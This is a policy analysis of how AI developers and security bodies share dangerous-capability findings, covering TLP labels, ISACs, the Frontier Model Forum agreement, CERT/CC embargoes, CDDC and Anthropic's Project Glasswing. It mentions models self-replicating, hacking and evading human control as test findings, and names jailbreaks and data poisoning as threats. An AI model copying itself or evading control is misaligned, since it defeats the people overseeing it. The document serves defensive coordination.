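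*Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations*, from the financial sector's information-sharing body, FS-ISAC, still uses WHITE and has no AMBER+STRICT. Its version of AMBER lets a bank inform the firms that protect it but not its clients, while CISA's does roughly the opposite. The French national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, says in its *Frequently asked questions* that it applies its own reading of TLP only to information it produces, and follows FIRST's definitions for outside material that has only a TLP label. The rule is sensible, but an analyst in France may have to treat two AMBER documents differently depending on who wrote them.

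Some of these differences may be deliberate. Thomas Millar, then co-chair of the FIRST group that maintains TLP, wrote in APNIC's *Enhancing Traffic Light Protocol with IEP* (2018) that many response teams knew the standard but preferred their own slightly different definitions. He also acknowledged complaints that AMBER was ambiguous. Version 2.0 later dealt with one source of that ambiguity, but FS-ISAC's definitions show that not every organisation has adopted it.

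There is much less evidence about how individuals behave. *Sharing, Compared* (Chi, 2024) surveyed 90 people who work with threat intelligence between September and November 2023. Legal liability and sharing restrictions had become the top obstacles since the previous survey, and several respondents named TLP as one of those restrictions. One complained that a document's TLP level had prevented them from sharing. Another said that small groups working under TLP:RED provided much better information, partly because members expected each other to protect it. A strict label can therefore encourage people to share more within a small group while stopping them from sharing with anyone else.

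Chi also asked whether respondents broke their organisations' rules when exchanging information, and most said they didn't. The question was about employers' policies rather than TLP, and people may not admit to breaking rules. The sample was small, and Chi cautions that the results are not statistically significant. The survey therefore can't show how often recipients ignore a label.

People may also break a label's rules by accident because they misunderstand the software. MISP has separate distribution settings for an entry and for the items inside it, and one MISP server can pass entries to others. In *A workflow and toolchain proposal for analyzing users’ perceptions in cyber threat*, Stojkovski and Lenzini (2021) described a user who limits an entry to "this community only" but sets the file attached to it to "all communities". MISP applies the stricter setting, so the file stays within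 the community, but a user could easily expect otherwise. To test whether users know who will be able to see an entry, Stojkovski and Lenzini proposed asking them to predict who could see each item and comparing their answers with what the software would do. They did not run the study, and they found little or no existing research on how usable such platforms are.

Poor control over who receives information can discourage sharing even if nobody breaks a rule. Paice and McKeown found that companies in the British energy sector had cooperated less because they could not separate intelligence or control who received it. A label would not have given them that control because it records the originator's wishes but does not enforce them.

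### Adding rules about use and time

FIRST designed its Information Exchange Policy (IEP) to express conditions that TLP cannot. Millar criticised TLP for specifying only who may receive the information. *Information Exchange Policy 2.0 Framework Definition* (MacDonald, McKitrick and Kaeo, 2019) sets out a machine-readable format that includes a TLP colour along with other conditions. The originator can require the recipient to encrypt the information when passing it on, forbid naming the source or reselling the information, and set start and end dates.

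Corvid could use the dates to set an embargo, attaching one policy that keeps its score AMBER until the model's release and another that makes it GREEN afterwards. A policy with no end date applies forever. If the two policies' dates overlap by mistake, recipients must apply a strict fallback policy, which treats the information as RED, until the overlap ends. Nobody can edit a policy once it exists, so if the release were delayed, Corvid would have to issue a new one and make sure that recipients used it.

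IEP is less useful for restricting training. It sorts permitted actions mainly by who could see them, from actions visible only on the recipient's own systems to actions that an attacker would notice. Training a model on a transcript happens on the recipient's own computers, so it would count as one of the milder actions, and even the strict fallback policy would allow it. Corvid could choose the setting that permits no action, but then the rival could not use the test tasks on its own model either. The best setting is probably the one that requires recipients to contact the originator before acting. The ban on resale wouldn't prevent training, because it covers only unmodified or equivalent copies and lets recipients sell information they derive from the original.

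The Permissible Actions Protocol (PAP) is a simpler add-on that uses traffic-light colours to show what recipients may do with information. OASIS's *STIX 2.1 PAP marking definition* (2022) explains that some defensive actions could alert attackers that someone has noticed them. In ANSSI's version, defenders may use PAP:RED information only on separate systems for investigation and detection. PAP:AMBER also lets them search their working network for signs of an attack, but not block the attacker's traffic, which PAP:GREEN allows.

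These rules make sense during a live intrusion, but a hacking evaluation on a simulated network usually has no outside attacker to alert. One ANSSI rule is still useful for AI findings. It bars recipients from submitting PAP:AMBER or PAP:RED information to online analysis services that may share it. An originator could extend that rule to outside chatbots, which staff might otherwise use to summarise a long transcript. PAP has no rule about training models on the information, so the originator would have to add one.

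Both add-ons also share some of TLP's problems. The 2019 version of IEP predates AMBER+STRICT and has no way to select it. Its rules for RED information also conflict, since a heading limits the information to the original recipient and the affected organisation, but the text below allows the recipient to share it with colleagues. Millar predicted that the first teams to adopt IEP would be at a disadvantage because few others would be ready to use it. In STIX, a common format for threat information, PAP is an extension rather than part of the core specification, so an exchange cannot assume that every recipient's software will recognise the marking.

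MacDonald and colleagues stress that an IEP is not a legal agreement. They let the designers of each exchange system decide whether a violation has consequences. But an IEP can link to a contract, which could forbid training and specify what happens if a recipient does it anyway. Members of a sharing body can also agree on such terms when they join. FS-ISAC has written its TLP definitions into its operating rules, and the Frontier Model Forum's member firms have agreed on a list of permitted uses.

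## Member networks: ISACs and the Frontier Model Forum agreement

A label records what the originator wants, but a membership network can also choose who receives information and require them to sign a contract first. American companies often share security information through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), most of which serve a single sector such as finance, water or health care. The Frontier Model Forum has built a smaller network for its six member firms, and the US government has planned an ISAC for AI.

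### A report's path through FS-ISAC

FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules* set out what happens if, for example, a regional bank discovers that someone has broken into its email system through an undisclosed flaw and reports it to the financial sector's centre.

The bank must already be a member. FS-ISAC accepts regulated financial firms and financial trade associations, vets each applicant and requires it to sign a membership agreement that includes the operating rules. Companies that sell security products or services can join on separate terms, but they cannot use the members' chat platform. Regulators cannot access the channels, except for authorised staff who need the information for purposes such as protecting the regulator's own systems. The bank can therefore describe the break-in without its supervisor reading the report. FS-ISAC runs a separate forum for central banks and regulators.

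Submission is voluntary. The bank's analyst can enter the report in Share, the centre's application for alerts, or send it by chat or email. Members may submit unpublished flaws and the methods for exploiting them, so the network handles material that an attacker could use directly. If the analyst doesn't choose a TLP label, the report is treated as AMBER. This is a much safer default than CISA's for unlabelled speech.

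FS-ISAC then removes the bank's name, unless the bank has explicitly agreed to be named. FS-ISAC still knows who sent the report, because its software checks that the sender is genuine. The reason given for anonymity in the rules of FS-ISAC's forum for regulators is that subscribers need faith that submissions will "pose no competitive threat".

Software then extracts the indicators of compromise (technical traces such as the address of the attacker's server) and compares them with earlier reports and commercial data. Analysts assess the submission and prepare an alert. They also write longer reports on particular attackers and sector-wide trends.

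The alert goes to groups that FS-ISAC defines by membership tier, region or shared interest. Some members also receive the indicators as a feed their security software can read. American community banks and credit unions with less than $1 billion in assets can choose to receive only critical alerts. FS-ISAC shares the bank's information with a government partner only with the bank's explicit permission, and it does not name the bank. A firm that leaves the network must still observe the limits on AMBER and RED information.

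Members pay for these services through annual dues. FS-ISAC sets each firm's tier by its industry and its assets or revenue. In 2025 the lowest tier came with one user licence for Share, while the highest had no limit. Only the top four tiers could attend the monthly meeting of security chiefs. Membership was already tiered in 2004, when CU Times reported packages from free to $49,950 a year, with critical alerts by email included in the free one.

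Regulators also helped the network grow, although they could not see what members shared. FS-ISAC's chief told CU Times (2016) that it had over 7,000 member institutions and had added more than 3,200 since January 2014. The chief credited most of this growth to financial regulators, who had recommended membership to the banks and credit unions they supervise. A government could likewise recommend that AI developers join a network, without demanding to read their reports.

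### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

On 28 March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that all six member firms (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed the agreement. The Forum had spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with the firms' experts and lawyers. It had also tried a simpler arrangement, helping to notify researchers at other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on misuse.

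The agreement is voluntary and covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** in frontier models, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulate them. Members can share who the attackers might be, how they operate and what traces they leave.
- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society. The Forum's examples are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, offensive cyberattacks and model autonomy.

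Hacking findings clearly belong in the last category, and replication findings presumably do too, as a form of model autonomy. If Corvid, the invented developer from the TLP example, were a member, it could share its model's score as a capability of concern and the gaps in its safeguards as a vulnerability. The flaw its model exploited in a remote-access product would fit less well, because the vulnerability category covers weaknesses in AI models.

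The Frontier Model Forum also limits what recipients may do with the information. Its May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, and the table shows how they apply to a hacking or replication finding.

| Permitted use | What a recipient could do with a rival's finding |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Profile likely attackers and the traces they leave |
| Safe development of models | Create training data that closes a known safety gap |
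| Incident response | Plan for a similar attack or loss of control |
| Model evaluations | Run a comparable test on its own model |
| Safeguards | Block attack methods that another firm has seen |
| Safety research | Study the risk and support independent testing |
| Safety guidance development | Change its internal policies and procedures |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Watch for similar misuse of its own models |
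| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix the same weakness in its own systems |

TLP has no rule about training, so this list fills a gap. A member may use shared information to train its model to be safer, but not to be better at hacking. These uses are hard to tell apart, because an elicitation method that reveals more of a model's ability in a test might also make the commercial product more capable. The brief describes no audit that would detect this and no penalty for it.

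The nine listed uses also don't plainly cover warning outsiders, such as a hospital or a government agency. A member that learned of a rival's replication result could improve its own monitoring, but unless the originator warns outsiders itself, the warning may reach only six companies.

The Forum describes a legal and technical set-up that allows confidential exchange, protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law. It has not said publicly whether recipients learn who sent a report, how many people in each firm can read it or how long they may keep it. FS-ISAC publishes its answers to most of these questions, so prospective members and outsiders can judge the arrangement without seeing any report.

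### What the Forum says its members shared

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, lists security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols among the information members had exchanged. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In May it called the first year's results "promising" and said the shared information had led to concrete safety and security improvements at member firms.

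These claims are hard to assess because the Frontier Model Forum has given no figures. Its standing page, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists three publications, the latest from May 2026. None of them includes the number of reports, the number of contributing firms or an example of a decision that a report changed. The Forum could publish totals for each category without revealing anything an attacker could use.

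It is also unclear whether members have exchanged any dangerous-capability findings. The February update says they shared "the covered information above", which would include capabilities of concern, but its examples are weaknesses and defences, not test results showing what a model can do. Members may well have started with jailbreaks because a firm can share them without revealing how strong its next model is.

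In February the Forum said it planned to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. In May it was still "working to expand" the arrangement to those companies and exploring how to share with governments. It has not announced that the pilot has begun.

### American plans for a government-backed network

The US government already had a channel for AI security problems when the Forum's members signed. In January 2025 CISA released a playbook for the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with industry and with US and foreign agencies. The playbook explains how partners can voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI systems, how that information is protected, and what CISA does when it receives a report. It would cover the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models, but it has no obvious place for a test result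 such as Zero Energy.

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for the creation of an AI-ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director. It would share information on AI security threats across critical infrastructure sectors. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector.

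The plan for an AI information-sharing center was still at an early stage in February 2026. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that agencies were circulating a draft memo, that the government was considering several options and that there was no timeline. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, Andersen wanted to balance government and industry leadership and avoid duplicating private groups' work.

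The AI-ISAC does not appear to have opened since then, and the government has focused on other bodies. A June 2026 executive order (Federal Register, 2026) directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with voluntary help from AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse finds and confirms software flaws and coordinates their repair. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 2 July as the deadline for forming it, and the White House announced a coordination group in mid-July. Corvid could report the remote-access flaw to the clearinghouse, but its model's score is outside the clearinghouse's remit.

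In October President Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society. CISA, which had been working on the AI-ISAC, was "nowhere to be seen" in it, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that calls for the government to make AI an officially designated sector and put CISA in charge of it. An AI-ISAC would then serve a recognised sector, as most ISACs do.

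### Existing centres or a new one

IT-ISAC, the IT sector's centre, thinks a new body is unnecessary. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up separate ISACs for phishing or custom malware. The government can already send information about AI threats to existing centres, which know their members' needs and exchange information with one another. The Forum's director made a similar case to Congress in June, arguing in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) that strengthening trusted channels would be faster and more effective than building institutions from scratch.

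Both organisations have a stake in this answer because a new centre might duplicate their work, but they are probably right about warnings for defenders. A bank needs to know what an attack looks like and how urgently to prepare, and FS-ISAC can already provide that information. Developers can also work with existing centres directly. In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI and the ISAC for state and local governments to explore how AI could improve those governments' defences.

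The argument is weaker for findings from a developer's own tests. IT-ISAC focuses on attackers who already use AI, while a test before release shows what attackers might be able to do later. Rival developers and evaluators need such a result first. Sending it to thousands of banks or utilities would add risk without telling most of them what to do.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose a new centre built around the developers. They object that the Action Plan's version would serve sectors that use AI and leave out the companies that build it. Their members would be:

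- five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI
- four cloud operators: Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle
- four government bodies: the National Security Agency, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence

Banerjee and Aarne propose that agencies tell companies about hostile groups, newly discovered flaws and attacks in progress. Companies would report incidents, new methods of attack and early signs of coordinated campaigns. Banerjee and Aarne also want a safe harbor, a legal rule that protects those who share information from specified liability, because existing antitrust protections may not cover information about attacks such as data poisoning. They say the Forum's agreement shows that companies see the need to coordinate, but criticize it for lacking government participation and adequate legal protection.

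The proposal aims to stop outsiders from secretly tampering with models. Companies would report attacks on themselves, as ISAC members usually do. To handle findings about models' hacking and self-replication abilities, the centre would need a category like the Forum's capabilities of concern, and its safe harbor would have to cover those findings too.

Bringing agencies into the group could also make companies less candid. American telecoms have shared information since 1984 through a centre that is now part of CISA. In May 2026 eight of them founded a private one, the C2 ISAC, which keeps government out of its discussions but plans to send the useful parts to federal agencies afterwards. Mark Clancy, T-Mobile's security chief, told Cybersecurity Dive that government involvement had made companies review and deliberate more before sharing, and that they had held back data on minor activity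 that turned out to be part of something bigger.

Clancy sits on the new centre's board and speaks for one company, but FS-ISAC also keeps regulators out of its channels. Unlike the telecoms, which would be summarising reports about attackers, AI developers would be summarising reports about their own products, so they would have a motive to leave out the worst parts. If they held developers-only discussions, they would therefore need to always give the government some minimum content, such as the score and the test conditions.

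### How well the ISAC model fits frontier developers

ISAC members mostly face the same outside attackers. When a bank reports an intrusion, other banks can block the attacker, and the reporting bank reveals little about its business. A developer that reports a dangerous capability, however, shows its closest competitors how far its product has advanced, sometimes before release. FS-ISAC forbids members to discuss competitively sensitive information, including their firms' plans, and its board can expel a firm that does. Any finding about an unreleased model comes close to what this rule forbids.

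The Forum's other two categories are much closer to what ISACs usually handle. People who try to steal one developer's model may try another's next, and jailbreaks also come from outside the company. A network of developers could work well for threats and jailbreaks even if its members kept their capability findings to themselves.

Removing the sender's name from a report hides its source far better in a large network. In 2016, an anonymous report at FS-ISAC could have come from any of about 7,000 institutions. At the Forum, each recipient would know that it came from one of five other firms, and could often narrow that down by considering which was about to release a model. Anonymity would also remove useful information, because defenders need to know whether the model will be open-weight and when it is due, and those details alone might identify the developer.

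A small membership need not prevent sharing. The C2 ISAC's eight founders compete with one another, yet their security chiefs make up its board (AT&T, *Eight Leading U.S. Communications Firms Form C2 ISAC to Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration*, 2026). The companies can gain a great deal from cooperating because each sees only part of an attack. For example, the server controlling a SIM box, a device that sends spam calls and messages, may be on a different company's network from the box itself. When T-Mobile found signs of SIM boxes, it told the other companies, which then found and blocked boxes on their own networks.

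Replication findings resemble this case more than hacking scores do. A model that copied itself might rent or break into machines at several cloud companies. Three of these companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, belong to the Forum, and each could look for the pattern on its own machines and add what it found. All a member could add to a rival's hacking score is the result of running a similar test.

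FS-ISAC's analysis stage would be worth copying, but with different methods. Its software handles server addresses and other data that a computer can compare. A capability finding makes sense only alongside its test conditions, so someone who understands evaluations would have to ask for missing details and put results into a common form. There would be few enough reports for people to read each one, which fits Meserole's advice to value signal over volume. It would be harder to find analysts whom all six companies trust with results from unreleased models. The Forum's public accounts don't mention such a team.

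Common testing standards would make the analysts' work easier. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. The authority would set standards and might not exchange findings, but agreed rules for reporting tests would help any network that did.

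### Developers and defenders outside the network

The Forum's agreement leaves out many of the people who could act on a finding. Government testers and independent evaluators are not parties to it, even though AISI produced the Zero Energy result. The operators of hospitals, water systems and other likely targets are not parties either. Meserole told Congress that recent hacking abilities followed a long-standing trend and should not have been a surprise, but acknowledged that policymakers had had little awareness of the trend. A private channel among developers could do little to change that. FS-ISAC's critical-alerts option suggests a remedy, which is to send outsiders a short warning without the transcripts or methods.

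Some frontier developers are also outside the Forum. Banerjee and Aarne include xAI among the companies their centre would need, but xAI is not a member. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) names Meta, Nvidia and the startup Reflection as American companies that offer open models, and of these only Meta is a member. The White House says its July coordination group includes open-source developers but has not said which, though Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that such developers were largely missing from the preview of its unpublished framework for reviewing models.

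Chinese developers may be the most important group missing from the Forum. They make the open-weight Qwen and GLM models, which featured prominently in the 2026 replication studies. Members can download and test those models without the developers' help, so they lose less information than they would if the models were closed. But they cannot use the Forum to warn a Chinese developer before it releases the weights, when a warning would be most useful.

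Membership would be hard to arrange because American firms are unlikely to give elicitation methods or transcripts to companies they suspect of copying their models. Meserole's testimony treats "adversarial distillation" as a threat to American security. The term refers to training a model on a stronger model's outputs on a large scale and against the provider's terms, which can transfer the abilities without the safeguards. Meserole mentions accusations against the Chinese developer DeepSeek. He also asked for clearer guidance on what export control law allows firms to share.

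A narrower exchange is easier to defend. A member could tell a Chinese developer that models of a certain strength had replicated themselves in a test, and describe the conditions in general terms, without explaining how they did it. Public releases and benchmarks already give rivals a good idea of what leading models can do, so any encouragement a competitor took from the news would probably be small compared with the value of having the developer run its own test before release.

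## Coordinators and embargoes: the CERT model

Someone who finds a software flaw usually needs to tell the vendor before anyone else, because only the vendor can fix it and the details would help attackers in the meantime. Security researchers do this through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes the flaw after a fix or an agreed delay. The period of silence is called an embargo. If the vendor doesn't answer, or the flaw affects several vendors, the finder can ask a coordinator for help. One of the best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

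### How CERT/CC handles a report

Suppose Corvid, the invented developer, tries to report the flaw its model exploited in a remote-access product, but the vendor ignores its messages. Corvid can send the details to CERT/CC through an online form. Its staff try to verify the report and then decide whether to take the case. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* says staff may decline a valid report because the flaw is minor or they lack the time. They also generally decline cases in which the finder only wants publication, since CERT/CC mostly publishes on flaws it has helped coordinate.

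If the staff accept the case, they contact the vendor and give it Corvid's name unless Corvid asks them not to. During the embargo, CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also allows them to inform anyone they trust who can contribute to a solution, including outside experts and vendors whose products are safe. They may also warn operators of critical infrastructure they believe are at risk. Unlike an ISAC, CERT/CC chooses these recipients case by case, so a power company could get a warning without being a member of any group.

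CERT/CC then works with the vendor on a patch and publishes a Vulnerability Note, a public description of the flaw. The note credits the finder and includes the vendor's statement, even if the vendor disputes CERT/CC's assessment.

Since October 2000, CERT/CC has by default published vulnerabilities 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists (CERT/CC, 2000). Under its guidance for vendors, the 45 days start slightly later, when CERT/CC first tries to contact the vendor, so a slow check of the report could add days to the embargo.

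CERT/CC may wait past the deadline if the repair requires a change to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. It may publish early if attackers are already using the flaw or the threat is especially serious. AI developers tend to do the opposite with capability findings, publishing less as the danger grows.

CERT/CC argues that 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet and that a shorter limit would not realistically help. It also rejects waiting indefinitely for a patch. In its experience, finders who see no prospect of responsible disclosure often publish on their own to force the vendor to act. A fixed date gives finders a reason to hold off publishing, and it also discourages the vendor from stalling.

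### Why cases with many vendors are harder

If the flaw is in a component that other companies have built into their products, CERT/CC has to find out which companies use it and then keep them on roughly the same schedule. Because a patch reveals the flaw, the first vendor to release one exposes the customers of every vendor that has not yet released its own.

The slowest vendor tends to determine how long an embargo needs to last. If each vendor independently had a 95% chance of being ready by day 45, all of them would be ready in about 60% of cases with ten vendors (0.95¹⁰) and 36% with twenty. Real vendors are not independent, since several may be waiting for the same fix from a supplier, but adding vendors still makes a common date harder to meet and increases the number of people who could break the embargo.

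A flaw in a shared standard takes even longer to fix, because the vendors have to agree on a new design before any of them can implement it. Even Project Zero, a Google team that finds software flaws and is known for strict deadlines, has made exceptions. It delayed publication for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor design. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* counts only five exceptions in 12 years.

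AI models could make such cases more common by finding the same mistake in many unrelated projects at once. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says the company aims to notify every affected maintainer before such a finding becomes public. That could mean contacting hundreds of volunteers who have never worked together.

### A proposal for the capability itself

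Corvid's test found a flaw in another company's product and gave evidence that Corvid's model can find and exploit such flaws. CERT/CC can coordinate the product's repair, but the patch won't change the model's ability. That ability threatens everyone who runs vulnerable software, so there is no vendor to notify about it.

The main proposal for coordinating a response to a dangerous capability is Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities (CDDC), which researchers published in 2024 after interviewing 66 experts. They based it loosely on vulnerability disclosure, but replaced the vendor with a wider group of defenders.

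Under CDDC, the finders could be developers, evaluators working for them, independent researchers or government testers. They would report to a coordinator, preferably a new office in the US government. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the serious ones to working groups of agencies, companies and outside experts. The researchers estimated that the office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports.

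CISA would lead the working group on hacking. The researchers found no comparable agency for model autonomy, which includes replication, so they proposed a team inside the coordinating office. That team would receive replication findings, but unlike CISA, it would have no established set of defenders to call on.

The trigger for a report is the least settled part of the scheme. CDDC borrows its definition of a reportable capability from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples include automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control. Many of the experts thought definitions like this were too vague. Developers might report almost everything to avoid penalties, or very little if they were unsure what the legal protections covered.

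To make the trigger clearer, the researchers wanted a standards body to rate capabilities by factors such as possible public harm and ease of exploitation. Each rating would lead to an action, as in a scheme CISA uses to decide whether a software flaw needs monitoring or an immediate response. The researchers also wanted to track small improvements, which might never raise an alarm individually but could add up to a dangerous capability.

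A report would contain the test results, the developer's safeguards and the computing power used in training. It would leave out the model's architecture, its training data, and the methods used to train and fine-tune it. Leaving these out would make a stolen report less useful, but if the developer had fine-tuned the model to elicit a capability, the coordinator's staff might be unable to reproduce the result from the report.

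Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities (CDDC) gives defenders useful time only if attackers do not know about the capability or cannot get a model that has it. An early report on a closed model can meet both conditions, but a capability in an open-weight model is unlikely to stay secret for long after the model's release.

The researchers named four obstacles:

- Tests are unreliable, and a test built for one company's model may not work on another's.
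- Companies fear leaks and legal trouble, and have no obvious office to report to.
- No US agency has the authority and staff to coordinate the reports.
- Nobody clearly owns the response to some risks, including model autonomy.

The third obstacle has probably grown since then. Biden's order required developers to report some test results. The researchers hoped Congress would strengthen that requirement, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No government appears to have set up a coordinator like the one in CDDC, and the Treasury's clearinghouse handles only software flaws.

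Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for a similar process among developers, who would tell one another about significant risks and the measures that reduce them. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement now gives six firms such a channel, but it has no public deadline and no coordinator to bring in outside defenders.

In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a disclosure system for flaws in general-purpose AI systems. Outside researchers would submit standardized reports, developers would protect good-faith testers from legal action, and shared infrastructure would pass reports to everyone affected. This suits a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, which resembles a software flaw that affects many vendors' products. The system fits less well when the finding is that a model can hack, because a model that is good at finding software flaws may be working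 as its developer intended.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried something close to CDDC in April 2026, but acted as its own coordinator. Through Project Glasswing, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, and did not release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Anthropic had announced the capability publicly, so the plan relied on limiting access rather than on secrecy.

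Access then widened. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join, after discussions with the US government and others. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that in October the company expanded a separate programme that lets vetted security professionals use its strongest models with fewer safeguards.

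The first partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. These companies were mostly checking their own code, so they could start repairs without waiting for an outside vendor to respond.

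Anthropic also scanned open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, and had to report each flaw there to someone else. Anthropic (2026) gives the following totals on its public dashboard. They run up to 2 November and cover all the Claude models it used, not just Mythos Preview.

| Stage | Findings in open-source software |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
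| Judged to be real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Not all the reports went through these stages in order. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without the firms' review, in some cases at the maintainers' request. Some of those 3,225 may be false alarms. The firms' count of real flaws also includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

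Even so, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the reported flaws. In May, Anthropic had counted patches for 75 (14%) of the 530 high- and critical-severity flaws it had reported, and it expected many more soon. The two percentages cover different levels of severity, and both include recent reports that maintainers had little time to address. But Anthropic acknowledged that it was adding to an overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. CERT/CC's process would face the same difficulty, because a coordinator cannot supply people to write the patches.

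Outsiders have questioned the figures. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws that both it and the maintainers had assessed as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's dashboard at the time listed 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger showed 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, but anyone can repeat these comparisons from Anthropic's published records. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) later disclosed that many reported findings had been duplicates, which the company removed from its November totals.

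The security writer Bruce Schneier made a broader complaint about the May figures in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. Anthropic withheld the details to protect users, but the hashes it published could not settle his complaint during the embargo. This is one reason to give an independent coordinator confidential access.

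An outside coordinator could also enforce the deadline. In June, VulnCheck found ten flaws that had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without publication. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were still unpublished after that limit and gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. The delay may have protected users who had no patch, but Anthropic had found the flaws, set the deadline and decided when to waive it. CERT/CC can also extend a deadline, but usually for flaws that someone else found.

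The programme's confidentiality rules caused a different problem by limiting what partners could share outside it. According to Tech Brew, the partners had originally asked for confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic later relaxed so that important information could spread further. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that regulators had privately pressed for the change because the programme excluded most financial supervisors. A supervisor can ask whether a bank is ready for a surge of patches, even though it cannot patch the bank's software itself.

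Anthropic could restrict its own model but couldn't stop others from building similar ones. AISI's estimated lag implied that open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's April level between August and November. CDDC's example of a hacking finding assumes more time, with defenders spending a year using the new model to fix major flaws before an adversary builds an equivalent. Seven months after Glasswing began, most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no patch. Restricting the model gave defenders a head start, but many maintainers lacked the capacity to use it.

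### What AI speed does to embargoes

An embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that older deadlines assumed two people were unlikely to find the same flaw independently. Anthropic now sees such independent discoveries more often as models improve. Garrity found 18 flaws in the company's ledger that someone had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

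If an attacker has a chance *p* of independently finding a flaw each day, the chance that it stays private for *n* days is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 0.1%, the flaw has a 91% chance of staying private through a 90-day embargo. When *p* is 1%, that chance falls to 40%, compared with 74% for a 30-day embargo. These rates are illustrative, but they show why a deadline that was once reasonable can become too long as *p* rises.

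A shorter deadline helps only if the vendor also works faster. If a patch takes 60 days, publishing on day 30 replaces a possible leak with certain exposure for the next 30 days. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) recounts that vendors raised this concern with Project Zero. They also feared that strict deadlines would push less serious flaws ahead of worse ones, or lead vendors who couldn't meet them to stop trying. Project Zero therefore decided to shorten its deadline in stages.

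| Coordinator or finder | Default time before publication | If attackers already use the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | May publish earlier |
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | 7 days |
| Anthropic | 90 days; from 1 January 2027, 30 for high and critical severity and 45 for the rest | 7 days |

Anthropic sets shorter deadlines for serious flaws because they could do more harm. Project Zero doesn't adjust deadlines for the severity of the flaws it reports, on the grounds that severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw.

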